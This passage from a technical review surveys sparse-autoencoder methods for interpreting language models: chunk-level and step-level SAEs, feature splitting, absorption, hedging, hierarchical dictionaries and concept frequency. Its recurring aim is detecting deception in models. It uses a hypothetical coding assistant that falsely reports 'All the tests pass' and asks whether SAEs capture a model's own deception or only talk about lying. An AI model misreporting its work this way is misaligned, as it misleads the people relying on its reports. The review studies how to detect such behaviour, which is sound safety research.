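The Joint-Chunk version does both. All its latents reconstruct $\mu_A$, while only the first half predict $\mu_B$:

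$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Joint}} = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}\left[\frac{\|\hat{y}_{\text{self}}(\mu_A) - \mu_A\|_2^2}{b_{\text{self}}} + \alpha\,\frac{\|\hat{y}_{\text{partner}}(\mu_A) - \mu_B\|_2^2}{b_{\text{partner}}}\right]$$

Each $b$ is the error from always guessing the average target, which puts the two errors on the same scale. The main experiments use $\alpha = 0.25$. All versions also have a small term that revives inactive latents.

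In the Cross-Chunk version, a property of A is useful only if it helps to predict B. The subject of a document usually helps, while an unusual word often doesn't. But language, genre and writing style also carry over from one chunk to the next, and a single false statement in A may not help the SAE predict B.

Wang and colleagues trained all three versions on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, with 65,536 latents and an average of 128 active per input. For comparison, they trained two token-level SAEs on the same billion tokens, a Temporal SAE and a BatchTopK SAE. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents across a batch.

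#### The census

To estimate how common high-level latents are, the researchers drew 1,000 latents at random from each SAE's dictionary. For each latent, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read ten passages that strongly activated it, each from a different document. The model was not told which SAE the latent came from. A latent counted as high-level if at least six of the ten passages shared a meaning or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, was enough to explain the similarity. By this standard, 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk latents were high-level, compared with 17.2% of the BatchTopK latents.

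With samples of this size the margin of error is about three percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the gap. The result depends on one language model's ability to tell a concept from a surface pattern, and on a generous definition of "high-level" under which a latent for volcanic eruptions could count. Because the judge was shown only strong activations, it could not detect whether a latent also fires weakly on unrelated text, as the Arabic feature did.

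Joint-Chunk SAEs with three larger values of $\alpha$ scored between 29.5% and 34.4%, so adding neighbour prediction did not raise the share above what averaging alone achieved.

The census is also an independent test of Temporal SAEs, and the result was disappointing. The Temporal SAE scored 16.8%, slightly less than BatchTopK, so there was no sign that rewarding consistency between neighbouring tokens makes high-level latents more common overall. However, the contrastive loss applied to only a fifth of the Temporal SAE's latents, and the census sampled the whole dictionary, so it could have missed a modest improvement among those latents.

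#### Backtracking without the usual words

Wang and colleagues tested abstract concepts more directly. They had a language model write 500 passages for each of five kinds of reasoning, including planning, induction and backtracking. For each kind, they used 400 passages to choose the latent that best identified it and kept 100 for testing. A passage counted as detected if the latent's activation exceeded a cutoff that at most 5% of ordinary documents reached.

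The language model then rewrote each test passage in two ways. One rewrite kept the reasoning but removed the words that usually accompany it. For example, "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" describes backtracking without the word "wait". The other rewrite kept such words but removed the reasoning. The Mean-Chunk latent detected 66% of the backtracking passages without cue words, while the latents from both token-level SAEs detected under 5%.

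The comparison favours the Mean-Chunk latent, because the rewrites removed the words that had activated the token-level latents but not whatever had activated the Mean-Chunk latent. In the other set, the researchers told the rewriting model to include those words. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the test centres on these words and defend it as realistic, because someone searching for reasoning wants to find examples that lack obvious cues. That is a good reason to care about the 66%, which is far above the 5% cutoff, but the low figures for the token-level SAEs partly reflect how the researchers built the test.

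They also tested whether the token-level latents would do better after averaging each latent's activations over chunks of 128 tokens and resetting the cutoffs. For BatchTopK on backtracking, this reduced false alarms on passages with only the cue words by 24 percentage points, but it also reduced detection of the original passages by 31 points. The Temporal SAE's results changed by no more than five points. The researchers kept the latents they had already chosen, but a different latent might have done better after averaging.

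The advantage is smaller across all five kinds of reasoning. Wang and colleagues' score is the average of the share of cue-free rewrites detected and the share of cue-only rewrites correctly ignored. BatchTopK scored 46.6%, the Temporal SAE 25.9%, and the Joint-Chunk SAEs with larger $\alpha$ between 59.2% and 64.0%. A latent that never fired would score 50%, since it would miss every cue-free rewrite and ignore every cue-only one. The Joint-Chunk SAEs therefore respond to something besides the cue words, but they are still unreliable detectors of reasoning.

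The passages also describe backtracking without necessarily making the model backtrack. For example, a model can read about a traveller who turns round at a blocked road without changing any plan of its own.

#### Finding the other half of a document

Cross-Chunk did best at retrieval. The task was to match a chunk to another from the same document, among 749 candidates of equal length, by comparing their latents. The two chunks shared very few words. Cross-Chunk ranked the right one in the top five for 77.0% of queries, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE, the better of the two token-level SAEs. Guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time.

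This is good evidence that the latents carry information beyond shared wording. But Cross-Chunk is trained to predict one part of a document from another, so the test suits it particularly well. Two parts of a document are also connected mostly by their subject, which two unrelated acts of deception would not share.

Which version does best also depends on the test. Mean-Chunk did best in the backtracking test, but it was no better than BatchTopK at placing scientific papers near others from the same field. With both versions, about 67% of a paper's nearest neighbours shared its field, compared with 71% with Cross-Chunk.

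### Regenerating a step of reasoning

A chunk of fixed length can begin or end in the middle of an argument. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide worked solutions into steps at punctuation or line breaks and try to isolate what each step adds. Their encoder compresses the earlier text and the new step into a sparse code, and their decoder has to reproduce the new step word for word from the earlier text and the code. Since the decoder already has the earlier text, the code needs to contain only what is new.

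Besides the length of its input, this differs from an ordinary SAE in its target, which is text rather than an activation. The encoder and decoder both start as copies of a small language model and are then fine-tuned for the task. The code is also not very sparse, with 16% to 29% of its entries active on average.

Yang and colleagues trained probes to predict properties of a step from its step-level code, and compared the results with those from a token-level SAE whose latents they combined over the step. On grade-school maths problems, the probes predicted whether a step was correct with 79% to 81% accuracy, compared with 74% for the token-level SAE and 70% for always giving the more common answer. On harder problems from MATH-500, the token-level SAE did slightly better, with 87% against 83% to 86%. The step-level codes had a clearer lead in predicting whether a step followed logically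 from the earlier ones, with 72% to 77% against 67%, although a language model supplied the correct answers for that test.

The biggest improvements were in predicting surface properties. On the grade-school problems, probes on the step-level codes predicted a step's length with a typical error of about 2 tokens, compared with 26 for the token-level SAE. Their uncertainty about the step's first token was equivalent to choosing among three or four equally likely tokens, compared with about 62 for the token-level SAE. This makes sense because a decoder can't reproduce a step exactly unless the code specifies much of its wording. Training on longer passages does not push an SAE towards abstract concepts if the target still contains all the words.

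Yang and colleagues suggest that language models have some information about whether a step will be correct before they generate it. Their probes don't establish this, because the encoder's input includes the finished step and a probe may be detecting correctness from that text.

Training only on reasoning text doesn't guarantee latents for reasoning either. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) trains an SAE with 256 latents on averaged activations from reasoning prompts only, and reports that the latents are highly informative about the prompt's domain, which again is closer to a topic than to reasoning.

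### States that last only a few tokens

Averaging suits properties that persist, but an enacted state may be brief. Suppose the coding assistant's false sentence from the earlier example, "All the tests pass", takes up about five tokens of a 300-token report. If the model represents the falsehood at strength 1 during those five tokens and nowhere else, its average strength over the report is only 0.017. Stronger properties, such as the topic, could then easily crowd it out, as happened to boasting in the Golden Gate example. Over a 32-token chunk containing the sentence, the average would be 0.16, which is still a large reduction.

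The model might instead represent an intention to mislead throughout the report, and averaging would then make it easier to find. Der and colleagues cite evidence that signals of a model's persona are spread over many tokens. They also cite a finding that the activation at a full stop summarises the preceding sentence. A plain average gives that full stop no more weight than any other token, so it may dilute the summary.

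Averaging also discards where in the text a concept occurred. Running a turn-averaged SAE on each token doesn't recover the position, because single-token activations are too different from the averages it was trained on. When Der and colleagues tried this, the squared error was 1.8 times the energy of the activations, so an SAE that always output zeros would have had a lower error. Temporal SAEs keep this information because they encode every token separately.

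Der and colleagues also built a compromise SAE, in which half the latents learn to reconstruct averages over turns while all of them together reconstruct single tokens. It did nearly as well as the specialised SAEs at both tasks, and on the digit puzzle it also produced a latent with a label about incorrect answers. But the judge found that its latents described a turn less completely, and they won only 31.5% of comparisons. On a separate measure, based on the similarity between the latents' descriptions and the summary, the same latents came second of five, so the size of this disadvantage depends a good deal on the measure.

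## Broad concepts divided among narrower features

Averaging over longer passages lets latents capture properties that change slowly through a text, but it doesn't determine how general each latent will be. A dictionary could contain one latent for animals, separate latents for dogs, cats and horses, or all of these. Training for sparsity often favours the narrow latents and leaves the broad one inactive on some examples it should cover, even if the model represents the broad concept clearly. This is a problem for anyone looking for a latent for deception or reasoning, since both come in many kinds.

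### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, a small SAE may have a single latent for mathematics where a larger one has separate latents for algebra and geometry. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and reports a real case from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. One SAE had separate latents for tokens that begin with a lower-case "l" and those that begin with a capital "L".

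Researchers tested for splits by training a probe on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a latent raises the probe's F1 sharply, the concept is probably split. For the letter L, a probe trained on two latents did much better than a probe trained on one.

A split like this does little harm, because the two latents are easy to find and together cover the concept. But the method needs labelled examples of the whole concept, and nobody has a complete list of the kinds of deception. An analyst who found a latent for fraud would have trouble knowing what else to look for.

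Combining latents also has a geometric limit. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as the set of activations it applies to and ask when ReLU latents can pick out that set exactly. Each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where several are active at once is convex, which means it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the activation for a wolf lies between those for a husky and a terrier, no such region can include all the dogs and exclude the wolf. Counting a token as a dog when any one of several latents is active would include the dogs and exclude the wolf, but only if the analyst had found all the latents.

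### Absorption in two dimensions

After splitting, an analyst has several latents that each do what their labels suggest. Absorption is harder to notice because the broad latent still exists and seems to work.

Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that stand for "animal" and "dog". Tokens that refer to dogs have the activation $p + c$, and tokens that refer to other animals have the activation $p$. Two dictionaries can reconstruct all of these tokens perfectly:

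| | Dictionary $\{p,\ c\}$ | Dictionary $\{p,\ (p+c)/\sqrt{2}\}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Code for other animals | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for dogs | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Active latents on dogs | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activations on dogs | 2 | 1.41 |

In the dictionary on the right, the dog latent writes both the animal and dog directions, so the animal latent doesn't need to activate on dogs. Under the L1 loss with $\lambda = 0.4$, after accounting for shrinkage from the penalty, the loss on a dog token is 0.72 with the dictionary on the left and 0.53 with the one on the right. The loss on other animals is 0.36 with either, so the dictionary on the right has the lower total loss however common or rare dogs are. It also reconstructs dogs better in a TopK SAE with $K = 1$, where the dictionary on the left would lose half of every dog token. With $K = 2$, both dictionaries reconstruct dogs perfectly,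 but the one on the right uses only one latent to do so, which leaves the second free to represent something else in the token.

An ordinary encoder can produce these codes. The animal latent's encoder direction is $p - c$, which gives 1 on other animals and 0 on dogs, while its decoder direction is still $p$. Chanin and colleagues named this effect feature absorption. The model's own representation hasn't changed, so a probe along $p$ would still detect "animal" at full strength in every dog token.

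The gap grows with the number of narrow latents. Suppose dogs make up 30% of references to animals, cats 25%, horses 20% and birds 15%, and each has its own direction perpendicular to the rest. Latents that combine $p$ with the cat, horse or bird direction each lower the loss, just as the one for dogs did. Once the dictionary contains all four, the animal latent fires on only the remaining 10% of references. Its precision is perfect, but its F1 is only 0.18. Its strongest examples might be heifers, newts and okapis, and an analyst could reasonably label it "unusual animals".

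The same argument applies to abstract concepts. If a model had a general direction for deception, and the dictionary had latents for fraud, bluffing and forged documents, the general latent might fire only on kinds of deception that lacked their own latent. The example assumes that the narrow concept never occurs without the broad one and that the two always appear in the same proportion, assumptions that real activations will not meet exactly.

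### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a small simulation. They trained an SAE with four latents on mixtures of four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. They then made one feature occur only alongside a more common one. The common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent added both features' directions to the reconstruction. The two features that remained independent were unaffected.

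The researchers tested real SAEs using the first letters of words. "Starts with S" is a broad category, and it is easy to check which words belong to it. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", trained probes on the activations at the word itself, and looked for the latent whose read direction best matched each probe.

One SAE on the model's third layer had a latent that seemed to detect an initial S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most words that begin with S but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fired instead. The "short" latent's write direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

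To test whether this component mattered, the researchers measured how far the model's score for S exceeded its average score for the other letters. Switching off the "short" latent reduced this difference far more than switching off any other latent. Once they removed the part of the latent that pointed along the probe's direction, switching off the rest had no significant effect. So the "short" latent had taken over information about the first letter.

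In SAEs with few active latents, the first-letter latents tended to miss many words but rarely fired on the wrong ones. Allowing more active latents tended to reduce the misses but increase the false firings. No SAE did as well as the probes. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and concluded that adjusting the size or sparsity would not be enough to prevent it.

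These experiments concern spelling, which is much more concrete than a concept such as deception. They show that absorption happens in practice, but not how often it affects abstract concepts. Measuring it for deception in the same way would require a probe that researchers trust and a reliable list of cases the broad latent should activate on.

### Hedging in small dictionaries

*Feature Hedging*, by Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), describes a problem with using a smaller dictionary to avoid absorption. A smaller dictionary has less room for narrow latents, but when it has room for only one of two related features, the latent that represents that feature also picks up part of the other. This happens because representing both imperfectly gives a smaller total error than representing one perfectly.

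In one of their examples, a broad feature occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with a narrower feature in another 10%. We can treat these as other animals and dogs. The SAE has a single latent that reads and writes the same direction, at an angle $\theta$ from $p$ towards $c$. Without a sparsity penalty, its average squared error is

$$0.5 - 0.3\cos^2\theta - 0.1(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2$$

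A pure animal latent, with $\theta = 0$, has an error of 0.10. The error is lowest, at about 0.07, when $\theta$ is 17 degrees. The best latent therefore contains some "dog" as well as "animal". Its activation is about 1.25 on dogs and 0.96 on other animals, and it adds a small "dog" component to the reconstruction of every cat. Adding a sparsity penalty did not change the best angle in the researchers' calculations.

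Hedging requires only that two features be correlated, whereas absorption requires one concept to contain the other. If the two features tend to exclude each other, the latent for one acquires a negative component of the feature that has no latent of its own. Abstract concepts may be especially prone to hedging. Text about deception often concerns money, secrecy or courts, so a deception latent in a dictionary without latents for those topics could contain a little of each. It would then fire more readily on text about a fraud trial than on text about a white lie.

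To measure hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, their write directions should shift along those of the new latents as the new latents take over some of their content. The researchers subtracted the shift expected along random directions and trained an unexpanded copy for the same length of time as a comparison. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much higher in the smaller ones but never reached zero. Since absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, no dictionary size avoids both problems.

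### Matryoshka SAEs

Several groups have tried to preserve broad latents by changing how SAEs learn. The method in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. Each consists of the first $m$ latents of the full dictionary and has to reconstruct the activation alone. In the TopK version the main loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|h - \hat{h}_m\|_2^2$$

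where $\hat{h}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents.

In the animal example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the animal latent. If this latent fires on a dog token, the dictionary's squared error is 1. If it doesn't fire, the dictionary reconstructs nothing and the error is 2. Absorption now increases the error because this dictionary has no dog latent to supply the missing animal direction.

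But the smallest dictionary is also a very narrow SAE. The angle of 17 degrees reduces its error just as before, so training encourages the animal latent to include some "dog". For this reason, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso say that Matryoshka SAEs trade absorption for hedging. They improved the balance by giving the nested dictionaries different weights in the loss, but both problems remained.

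*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs are usually the best or close to the best at detecting concepts with a few latents, removing a chosen concept and removing spurious correlations. Their results on these tests hold steady or improve as the dictionary grows. However, the paper notes that nothing in the design guarantees that the same broad latents will reappear in another training run or at a different sparsity level.

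### Building the hierarchy into the SAE

Another option is to prevent a narrow latent from firing without its parent, as Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) do in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. Their hierarchical SAE has an upper layer of ordinary latents, each with its own small SAE. The small SAE runs only when its upper latent is active, and at most one of its 16 or 64 latents can fire. The hierarchical SAE then represents "corgi" as the sum of a direction for "dog" and a smaller correction that distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

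These SAEs were trained on a billion activations from Gemma 2-2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages. On the first-letter test, the hierarchical SAEs still showed absorption, but less than ordinary ones, and it rose more slowly with size. Some absorption may remain because the restriction applies only between an upper latent and its own small SAE, so an upper latent for dogs can still absorb an upper latent for animals.

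The researchers also translated 1,000 English texts into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight most active latents on the last token of each version. The English and French versions shared 3.8 of the eight on average, compared with 3.1 for an ordinary SAE. The improvement was similar for other pairs of languages, but most of the eight still differed between the English texts and their translations.

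One of their examples, an upper latent for marriage, comes fairly close to an abstract concept. It responds to "nuptials", "betrothed" and the Hindi word "shaadi", and its lower latents distinguish divorce, engagement and marriage itself. However, the strongest contexts for the lower latents include a place called Bridal Falls and a proposed tie-up between Oracle and another company. The business deal might be a reasonable extension of "engagement", but Bridal Falls is related to marriage only by its name.

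### SAE++ and the argument against stacking

A broad concept might also be recoverable from the write directions of the narrow latents, even when the broad latent is inactive. In the absorbed dictionary, the latents for dogs and cats write $(p + c_1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(p + c_2)/\sqrt{2}$. These directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because both contain the animal component $p$.

*SAE++*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), uses such similarities to build a second level. One SAE learns from the model's activations, and another learns to reconstruct the first one's write directions $w_j$ from a sparse code $f_j$:

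$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\|w_j - \hat{w}_j\|_2^2 + \lambda_2\|f_j\|_1\right)$$

The researchers train both SAEs together, so the second can influence which directions the first learns. In one example from image data, latents for trucks and jeeps fall under a second-level latent for vehicles.

A more obvious way to add a level would be to feed the first SAE's codes, rather than its directions, into a smaller and sparser SAE. Zhao and colleagues argue that this fails because there are too many possible codes. If the first SAE has 1,000 latents and activates six at a time, there are more than a quadrillion possible combinations of active latents. A second SAE that activates two of 500 latents has only 124,750 combinations. The strengths of the two active latents can carry extra information, but not enough if small changes in them can change the output only by a limited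 amount. Under that condition, by their theorem, no encoder and decoder can reconstruct every possible code accurately once the first dictionary is large enough.

The theorem's standard is demanding, though, because it covers every possible combination of latents, and real text and images use only a small part of them. A latent for tennis rackets, for example, is much more likely to occur with tennis than with plumbing. A higher level is also meant to discard detail, so failing to reconstruct every code isn't necessarily a defect. Zhao and colleagues say they are isolating a way stacking can fail and don't claim that it always will. Their experiments are better evidence than the theorem. On ImageNet photographs with the model Qwen3-VL, the stacked SAE scored 0.33 on a measure of how similar the latents under one parent are, while SAE++ scored 0.78 and a Matryoshka SAE 0.58.

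SAE++ had the highest average on this measure in all twelve combinations of three models and four image collections. The measure compares the average images that sibling latents respond to, so it also rewards near-duplicates. In two of the collections, the median for Qwen3-VL was 1.000, so siblings under a typical parent responded to almost exactly the same average image. Some of those groups may be repeats of one concept rather than a hierarchy. Ordinary clustering of the write directions after training also did fairly well on ImageNet, averaging 0.70.

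A steering test gives clearer evidence that the groups are useful. The researchers took ten second-level concepts, such as "table", and tried to make Qwen3-VL mention each one when describing 100 images. Activating the whole group of latents succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 60% for its best single latent and 41% for a matching Matryoshka group. All of this evidence comes from images, and vehicles and tables are less abstract than deception.

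### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

Each of these designs arrived with its own tests, which makes them hard to compare. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) ask in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* what any hierarchy of latents should satisfy. They derive seven requirements, with a measure for each:

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Each latent is interpretable | Similarity of the images that activate it |
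| A parent is more abstract than its child | Share of pairs in which the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Siblings belong together | Similarity of the siblings' strongest images |
| A child's presence implies its parent's | How often the parent is active when the child is |
| The parent is at least as active as the child | How often this holds when both are active |
| Parents usually appear in a specific form | How often an active parent has an active child |
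| Parent and child rise together | Rank correlation between the parent's activation and its strongest child's |

In the animal example, the absorbed dictionary completely fails the fourth requirement because its animal latent is never active on a dog, whereas the dictionary $\{p, c\}$ fully meets it.

Grandien and colleagues compared six SAE designs, each with roughly 6,100 latents, on image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4. Only the hierarchical SAE has an explicit hierarchy. For the others, they linked a child latent to a parent latent if the parent was active in at least 90% of the child's occurrences, weighted by the child's activation.

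On CLIP, about a third of the latents in an ordinary TopK SAE were part of such a hierarchy. The parents were generally more abstract than their children and the siblings belonged together, so hierarchies can appear without special training. But the children were seldom active alongside their parents, and when they were, their activation strengths matched poorly. Most of the hierarchies had only two levels.

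A Matryoshka SAE, which uses nested dictionaries, reduced absorption but mostly learned broad latents, and parents were about as abstract as their children. Another variant, which must reconstruct the input with the same dictionary at several sparsity levels, did best overall. Of the 3,341 latents in its hierarchy, 1,147 were at the third level or deeper, but latents became hardly any more specific below the second level. About 1,700 latents may be redundant because they fired on so many of the same images as a sibling.

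The hierarchical SAE did poorly in this comparison. Parents and children were active together, as the design requires, but the children were almost never more specific than their parents, and many had no recognisable meaning. Muchane and colleagues had reported much better examples from text. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Grandien and colleagues used images and only 361 upper latents, while the SAEs that produced the text examples had thousands. Still, a hierarchical architecture can produce the right pattern of activity without a hierarchy of concepts.

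Grandien and colleagues also distinguish hard absorption, in which the parent latent does not fire, from soft absorption, in which it fires more weakly. Suppose a latent for dogs adds $0.5p + c$ to the reconstruction, scaled by its activation, and a token contains "animal" at strength 1 and "dog" at strength $s$. The dog latent fires at $s$ and supplies $0.5s$ of "animal", so the animal latent needs to supply only $1 - 0.5s$. The more clearly the token refers to a dog, the more weakly the animal latent fires. An analyst who used its activation to measure how animal-like something is would rank a vague reference to a dog above a clear one.

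Every design had many families of latents in which the parent weakened as its children strengthened, although the average correlation was positive. Hard absorption also persisted, and the main results probably understate it. A parent is linked to a child only if it is active in 90% of the child's occurrences, so a parent that is inactive in most of a narrow latent's occurrences is never linked to it. When the researchers built the hierarchies with a different similarity measure, parents were missing much more often. They suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent activity might be more useful than a sparser one without it.

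The measures depend on the similarity of images, so a broad latent and an incoherent one both count as "abstract" because both respond to varied images. The measure of abstractness put 94% of parent-child pairs from ImageNet's existing category tree in the expected order, but that tree contains only coherent categories. Some of the hierarchies also follow words more than concepts. One latent in CLIP's representation covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, apparently because CLIP learned from captions and people use the word "pool" for all three.

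### No single correct dictionary

The size and sparsity of a dictionary may affect splitting and absorption, but Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no particular choice gives the right set of latents. They combine SAEs of different sizes to show that a given dictionary is incomplete. They also train small SAEs on the write directions of trained SAEs, and find that a latent often breaks down into a combination of latents from a smaller SAE. The latents of a larger dictionary therefore aren't necessarily closer to indivisible units. They recommend choosing a size that suits the task.

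Two SAEs of the same size can also learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared with both seeds. TopK SAEs varied more between seeds than L1 SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

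The features that fail to reappear seem to be less important. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another training run. The stable features were mostly responsible for reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface forms and had little effect individually. Yet groups of them reflected the same low-dimensional regions of activation space in every run, much like the latents that jointly trace a curve.

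Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer more optimistic evidence in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They propose that models do have a unique set of basic features, and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. They tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,000 latents had a match in every larger size. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, whereas principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data, usually produced no matches.

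Their theory also predicts that a broad feature lost to splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough. They tested this on hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. Recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest dictionary sizes, and some broad features disappeared at intermediate sizes and then returned.

This differs from the animal example, in which training always prefers the absorbed dictionary, because the theory limits the number of active latents but doesn't reward using fewer. If the limit leaves room for both "animal" and "dog", the dictionary $\{p, c\}$ has no disadvantage. Recovering the broad latent therefore depends on choosing a suitable limit, as capturing a curve does.

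The 70% and 30% figures are also compatible, because they apply to different features. A dictionary of 4,000 latents contains mostly common features, while a dictionary of 131,000 has room for many rare ones. Whether a latent for deception would be among the stable features probably depends on how often deception comes up in the training text and whether the model represents it with one direction or several.

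A single SAE can't establish that a latent is "the" deception feature of a model, because an SAE with a different size, sparsity budget or seed might divide deception differently. Finding a latent that fires on the same cases across such changes would be much better evidence that the latent reflects something in the model. This evidence still wouldn't show what the latent represents, since several SAEs could all learn a latent for the vocabulary of lying.

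## Concepts that are rare in the training text

An SAE has a limited number of latents, and training favors those that reduce the loss most. If a concept hardly ever occurs in the SAE's training text, the SAE may have no latent for it, even if the language model has a clear direction for it. How often this happens to abstract concepts depends on what counts as an occurrence of the concept.

### How frequency enters the loss

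The training loss is an average over tokens. Suppose a concept has its own direction, perpendicular to all others, and is present at strength $a$ on a fraction $p$ of tokens. Without a latent for it, each of those tokens adds $a^2$ to the L1 loss. With a latent at its best activation, $a - \lambda/2$, each adds only $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$. The latent therefore lowers the average loss by

$$p\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

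With $\lambda = 0.4$, a latent for a concept present at strength 1 on one token in a thousand lowers the average loss by 0.00064. A latent for a concept on one token in a million lowers it by less than a sixth of that, even at strength 10. A latent may also lower the loss more by splitting a common concept into narrower versions than by representing a rare one.

Rarity also slows learning, because a latent's weights normally change only when it is active. Latents that fire too rarely get almost no training signal and can become "dead", meaning they stop firing for good, as Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*.

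### Dictionary size and concept frequency

Templeton and colleagues measured how a concept's frequency in the training text affects whether an SAE has a feature for it, using three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave Sonnet a short prompt naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. A latent described as "mid-20th century physicists" would not have counted as a feature for Feynman.

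Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. To learn why some concepts had features and others didn't, they took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAEs' training data.

In each SAE, a concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The three SAEs had about 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million live latents, so in the largest, a concept needed to occur roughly once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance. The largest SAE had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but 65% of them were dead, so its threshold was only about eleven times lower.

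Some of those latents may have been rare rather than dead. The researchers counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. A latent that fires on average once every 12 million tokens would be counted as dead more than 40% of the time.

Templeton and colleagues speculate that the pattern comes from Zipf's law, under which the $n$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/n$. If an SAE with $N$ live latents learns roughly the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest concept it learns will have a frequency proportional to $1/N$. On this reasoning, an SAE would need about a billion live latents to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

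A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which together identify New York City. An analyst searching for a single latent would miss this combination.

For the frequency analysis, the researchers chose only concrete concepts that a single unambiguous word could express. Counting words still caused some errors, since "lead" is a verb as well as an element. Word counts can't measure how often deception appears in the text, so the threshold of one in 12 million may not apply to it.

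### Are abstract concepts rare?

Broad categories are more common than their members, since every reference to a dog is also a reference to an animal. If an SAE has working latents for dogs and horses but not for animals, absorption explains the missing latent better than rarity does. Concepts without a physical referent aren't necessarily rare either, since people often write about justice.

Rarity is a more serious problem for the model's own states, such as deceiving someone. Web text often mentions deception, but researchers usually collect activations while the model reads text that people wrote, and the model isn't deceiving anyone then. The training data could therefore contain no examples of the model deceiving someone. If so, a latent for that state would not reduce the autoencoder's training loss, and training a larger dictionary on the same text would not help.

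An SAE trained on web text could still have a latent that responds to the model's own deception, if the model uses the same direction to represent a character's lies and its own. Finding out whether it does requires examining the model, because word counts in the training text don't show which directions the model uses.

### Refusal in web text and chat data

Refusal is a good test of this problem because chat models do it, but web text contains few examples of a user asking a chatbot for something harmful. Arditi and colleagues had previously found a "refusal direction" in chat models, so researchers could check whether an SAE recovered a direction they already knew to be important.

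In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the middle layer of the small model Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. One used the Pile, a large collection of mostly ordinary text, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. The researchers put both datasets into the model's chat format and kept all other settings the same.

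They computed the refusal direction $r$ from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, as the difference between the average activations on the last token. Replacing each activation with its reconstruction gives the SAE's version of the direction, $\hat{r}$:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat{r} = D\left(\bar{z}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{z}_{\text{harmless}}\right)$$

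The offset $b$ cancels, so $\hat{r}$ is a weighted sum of the latents' write directions. Each weight is the difference in that latent's average activation between the two sets, as in contrastive selection.

The SAE trained on chat data reconstructed the direction much better. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to approximate $r$ better than a single latent from the chat SAE did. Such a large gap was hard to predict from standard measures. On chat text, the two SAEs explained 81% and 75% of the variance.

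The latent closest to the refusal direction also differed between the two SAEs, in a way that resembles the difference between enactment and mention. The chat SAE's latent fired mostly on the formatting tokens at the end of a harmful request, just before the model would refuse. The Pile SAE's latent often fired on or near words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", wherever they appeared in the request.

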